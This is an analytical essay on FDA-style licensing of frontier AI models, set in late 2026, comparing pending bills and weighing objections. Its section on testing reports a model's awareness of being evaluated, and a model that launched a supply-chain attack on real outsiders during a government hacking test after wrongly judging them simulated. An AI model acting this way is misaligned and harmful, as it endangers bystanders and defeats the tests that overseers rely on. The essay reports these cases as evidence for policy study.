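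A deadline can weaken a review too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block one. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could go ahead. The Institute pointed out that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The 60-day rule for drugs, which Congress ended in 1962, also let a product go ahead if the review was not finished in time.

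Salvador argued that any regulator able to force recalls would be "an approval regulator in all but name", since it would have de facto control over what companies released. This is plausible if the regulator can act quickly and on its own judgment, because a company would not want to launch a model it might soon have to withdraw. It is much less convincing if the regulator must first prove an imminent catastrophe in court. The argument also fails for open-weight models, because no regulator can recall every downloaded copy.

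### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives the government less authority than any of these bills. It asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release.

The period matches the FDA's 30-day review before the first human trial of a drug, but the FDA can stop the trial. The order also lacks the main elements of drug approval, since a developer does not have to submit its model or prove that it is safe. The company with the unclear biology results could decline the review, or accept it and release the model regardless of the findings.

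In practice, the administration may be asking for more than this. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company might comply to stay on good terms with the government, but such cooperation depends on who is in office, while a statute would also bind companies under later presidents.

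### Status in December 2026

None of the bills is law. The table shows how each text would work and how far it had got by 5 December 2026.

| Text | Who examines the model | What could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No government approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
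| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government order against a dangerous model | Before the House, without Obernolte's formal support |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | The developer's failure to take part, but not a bad result | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court ruling, after the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws |
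| Executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing in the order | Issued in June 2026 |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. That month Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, citing incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

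Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but to enact a bill they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

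## The objections to licensing and the replies

At the May 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed an alternative to licensing that she called "precision regulation". According to the transcript from the Senate Judiciary Committee, she wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than "the technology itself". Congress would define which uses were high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell consumers when they were dealing with AI. For high-risk uses, companies would also test for bias and attest that they had done so.

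If regulation depended on how a model is used, the same model could face strict rules when a bank screens loan applicants with it and almost none when a student summarises a book with it. Much of the law for this already exists. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that a company is liable for discrimination in hiring or lending whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) said that a new "super-regulator" for AI could duplicate or contradict the work of the many agencies that already have authority over it. It supported incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight instead.

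The plan works best when the user is a business that already has a regulator. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment, and the developer may be the last company able to prevent the harm. Regulating uses and licensing models therefore address partly different dangers, and Congress could do both.

### What would the regulator approve?

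The FDA judges a drug for a stated use and agrees with the company on an "end point", the outcome that will show whether the drug works. For a blood-pressure pill, that might be a fall in blood pressure. If the real outcome takes too long to appear, researchers may measure a substitute, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient has a lasting remission.

General-purpose models have no obvious end point for a test to measure. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) noted that developers seldom make specific, testable claims about these models and that nobody knows the full range of uses in advance. It concluded that the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the models underneath them, and that financial regulation, with its treatment of systemic risk, might be a better guide for the models. The institute had convened specialists in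 the FDA, the drug industry and AI, and when asked whether the country needs an FDA for AI, many of them answered, "No, at least not in that exact form."

The drug market also has safeguards that AI lacks, since doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, while a chatbot reaches the public directly. Developers keep changing their models, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, but when an employer screens job applicants with AI, the employer benefits and the applicants bear much of the risk. A benefit-risk judgment would then have to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

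A regulator could avoid some of these problems by checking each model for a list of dangers before approving it. Whether a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon does not depend on what its customers want it for. Salvador's scheme works roughly this way and sets requirements that each model must meet.

This approach drops the FDA's test of effectiveness, which the AI Now Institute considered a serious loss. The institute argued that AI will always carry some potential for harm, so a regulator has to ask whether the benefits justify the risk, and that good evidence of specific benefits is scarce. A regulator that looks only at dangers must decide in advance how much risk to accept, however useful the model is. Aviation regulators manage with a similar limitation, since they certify that an aircraft is safe to fly but not that its flights are worthwhile.

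General-purpose models have no stated use, which is a good reason not to copy drug approval for them, but a regulator could still assess them against named dangers before approving them. The objection hardly applies to single-purpose products, such as the self-driving cars Tutt discusses.

### Can tests support a verdict?

A list of dangers is useful only if tests can detect them. Drug researchers often don't tell patients which treatment they are getting, because expectations can affect results. AI evaluators have a harder problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

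Anthropic has published some evidence on evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models. Its investigators examined the model's internal states during simulated conversations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complained that the company had barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot correct the test results for this effect.

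Tests can still reveal a good deal. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to carry out a "supply-chain attack" on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Such an attack tampers with software or services that the targets rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-creation of the test in simulation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated.

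A bad result is thus more informative than a good one, and under approval rules the remaining doubt counts against the developer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A regulator that demanded this guarantee would have to refuse every frontier model, while one that accepted much less could give the public false confidence in the models it approved.

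A power to block models fits this evidence better, since the government needs only a bad test result to act. But it leaves the public exposed to dangers that the tests miss. Monitoring after release may not catch those dangers either, because UK AISI found that several properties that let other systems detect a misbehaving model are weakening.

The weakness of current tests is mainly an objection to approval based on passing tests. Some licence conditions, such as protecting a model against theft and reporting incidents, do not depend on how the model behaves in tests. *Certified Safe* itself listed creating reliable experiments as one of five major challenges, and urged agencies, companies and researchers to start improving evaluations long before approval regulation began.

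Vague standards would also cause trouble in court. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress only told a regulator to approve "safe" models, a developer could ask a judge to decide what that meant. The AI Now Institute advised Congress to give any new agency express authority to interpret such terms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. It also concluded that the government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. That definition would matter most if the regulator wanted to revoke a licence.

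### Large companies and political control

In 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this concentration would itself be dangerous. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. A few developers would also have great influence over which opinions people encounter. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics, companies and non-profit groups to build and evaluate advanced models instead.

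Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would spare small developers. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at more than $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion by 2027. A fee as large as the FDA's $4.6 million would add less than 5% to the 2024 cost. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would not need a licence.

But a threshold would only reduce the harm to competition, because a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to cross it. Preparing an application and waiting for an answer would probably be a greater burden than the fee, and large companies can bear it more easily. Reason reported that Marcus, who supported licensing, had warned that big companies could afford to comply with complicated rules that would shield them from smaller rivals. The AI Now Institute called the FDA a clear example of how regulation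 can hinder competition.

Kapoor and Narayanan also saw the industry's lobbying for licences as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency that oversees them. Altman's later retreat from his 2023 position makes it less likely that OpenAI saw licensing as a lasting commercial advantage. But the risk of capture would remain no matter who first proposed the law.

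The FDA's experience is mixed. The AI Now Institute cited an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. Staff also move between the agency and the companies. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. An AI regulator could have a further conflict of interest, because it might need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to test models, including theirs.

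Congress could fund the regulator from taxes and restrict the jobs its staff can take after they leave, as Blumenthal and Hawley's framework partly proposed. Job restrictions would make recruiting harder, though, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

More direct evidence of pressure from politicians had emerged by late 2026. CAISI, the federal testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported, citing two former officials, that the White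 House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent leader, as one director had lasted only days in April and the next had resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems.

Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The episode matters for the three bills of late 2026 because each would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, where the centre already is. An administration that can redirect the testers could approve a dangerous model from a friendly company or block a safe one from a rival.

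The risk that officials would misuse licensing powers is a reason for fixed terms of office, secure funding and published decisions. The risk is not unique to licensing, because the same officials could also misuse a power to block releases. The FDA itself is not fully independent, since it is part of a government department. Political disputes over medical products during the COVID-19 pandemic led some people to propose making it an independent agency.

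### Open-weight, foreign and internal models

Kapoor and Narayanan's other main argument was that the government could not enforce licensing. Malicious developers would ignore the law, and the government would have to monitor data centres, with foreign cooperation, to find them. The task would grow as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They wrote that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but would delay the problem by a few years at most.

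This argument is hard to reconcile with their warning about concentration, since an unenforceable rule will not keep competitors out. Both could be true only if honest companies obeyed the law while others evaded it. A few years might still be useful if developers and governments used the time to improve tests and defences.

More recent evidence suggests that licensing American companies would gain much less time than that. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months. Both figures measure general ability, so the gap could be wider or narrower for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

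Raschka also put Amazon's Ergo model 177 days behind the frontier. An American licence would bind Amazon but not a developer in China, so it would restrict the open-weight model that is further behind and leave the leading one unrestricted. The FDA can have border officials detain a foreign drug that appears to break its rules, but those officials cannot intercept a model download. Congress could forbid American companies to host or sell unlicensed foreign models, which would limit the models' commercial use but not stop a criminal who already had a copy. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

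A high threshold would also leave smaller models unlicensed. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing would be especially inadequate if it covered only the largest models.

An FDA-style licence could also miss models that a company keeps for its own use. The FDA's main power over a drug company is to keep a drug off the market, but an AI developer may never sell the model that writes its code or runs its research. *Certified Safe* listed unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, first among the challenges to its scheme. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a test, which shows that a model can endanger them even when no customer is using it. A licence required only for release would not cover such cases, but rules that apply from training, or from internal use as in the SAFE AI Act, could.

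The existence of foreign open-weight models is close to a decisive objection to licensing if the purpose is to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, unless other governments adopt similar rules. The objection is much weaker if licensing is meant to make the leading American developers take precautions with the models they build and run. Those developers reach new abilities first, and even a three-month lead gives others some warning.

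### What does delay cost?

*Reason* blamed the FDA for the 12 to 15 years that a new drug takes to get from the laboratory to the patient. It also asserted, without figures, that delayed approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals followed by withdrawals would. The FDA could plausibly be too cautious, because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but seldom those who died waiting for a good one. But the agency's own review takes only about 8 to 12 months of those years. Laboratory work and trials take up most of the rest, though the law requires many of the trials.

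Even the eight months of a priority drug review is a long time in AI. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by 12 November Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2. A review of that length begun in July would still have been under way when both successors arrived. Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.7 during an eight-month review.

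The delay could also work against safety. If open-weight developers kept their present pace, a model that waited eight months for approval would go on sale four or five months after people could download an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight developers might slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from, but probably not by that much.

The comparison with drugs exaggerates the harm of delay in one respect. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, whereas people waiting for a new model can keep using the old one. They lose only the improvement, although that could be valuable for medical research or finding security flaws. Reason's preference for quick approval also assumes that the regulator can withdraw a product that turns out badly, which is true of a model that runs on its developer's computers but not of an open-weight model.

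The AI Now Institute answered complaints about delay by arguing that review produces knowledge as well as safety. It drew on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA requires companies to do the research, analyzes their data itself and sometimes disagrees with their conclusions. A 2007 law required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. AI companies usually choose their own tests and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. The institute's argument is a good one, because the information from reviews would help researchers, customers and other regulators even if an AI licensing agency rarely refused a model.

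But this argument supports compulsory testing and disclosure at least as strongly as approval. The institute thought that documentation requirements alone would be a large improvement. Approval adds a strong incentive to provide evidence, since a company that withholds it cannot sell its product, while a rich company may treat a fine as a business expense. The public also learns little from a regulator that keeps its findings to itself, as the federal testing centre had begun to do.

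The harm from delay is a strong argument against a review as long as the FDA's, but a much weaker one against a review of a few weeks. A short review would leave less time to find hidden faults, which are already hard to find with current tests. Marcus's idea of releasing a model to a limited number of users first would ease this problem for hosted models, because the regulator could continue its review while some people benefited from the model.
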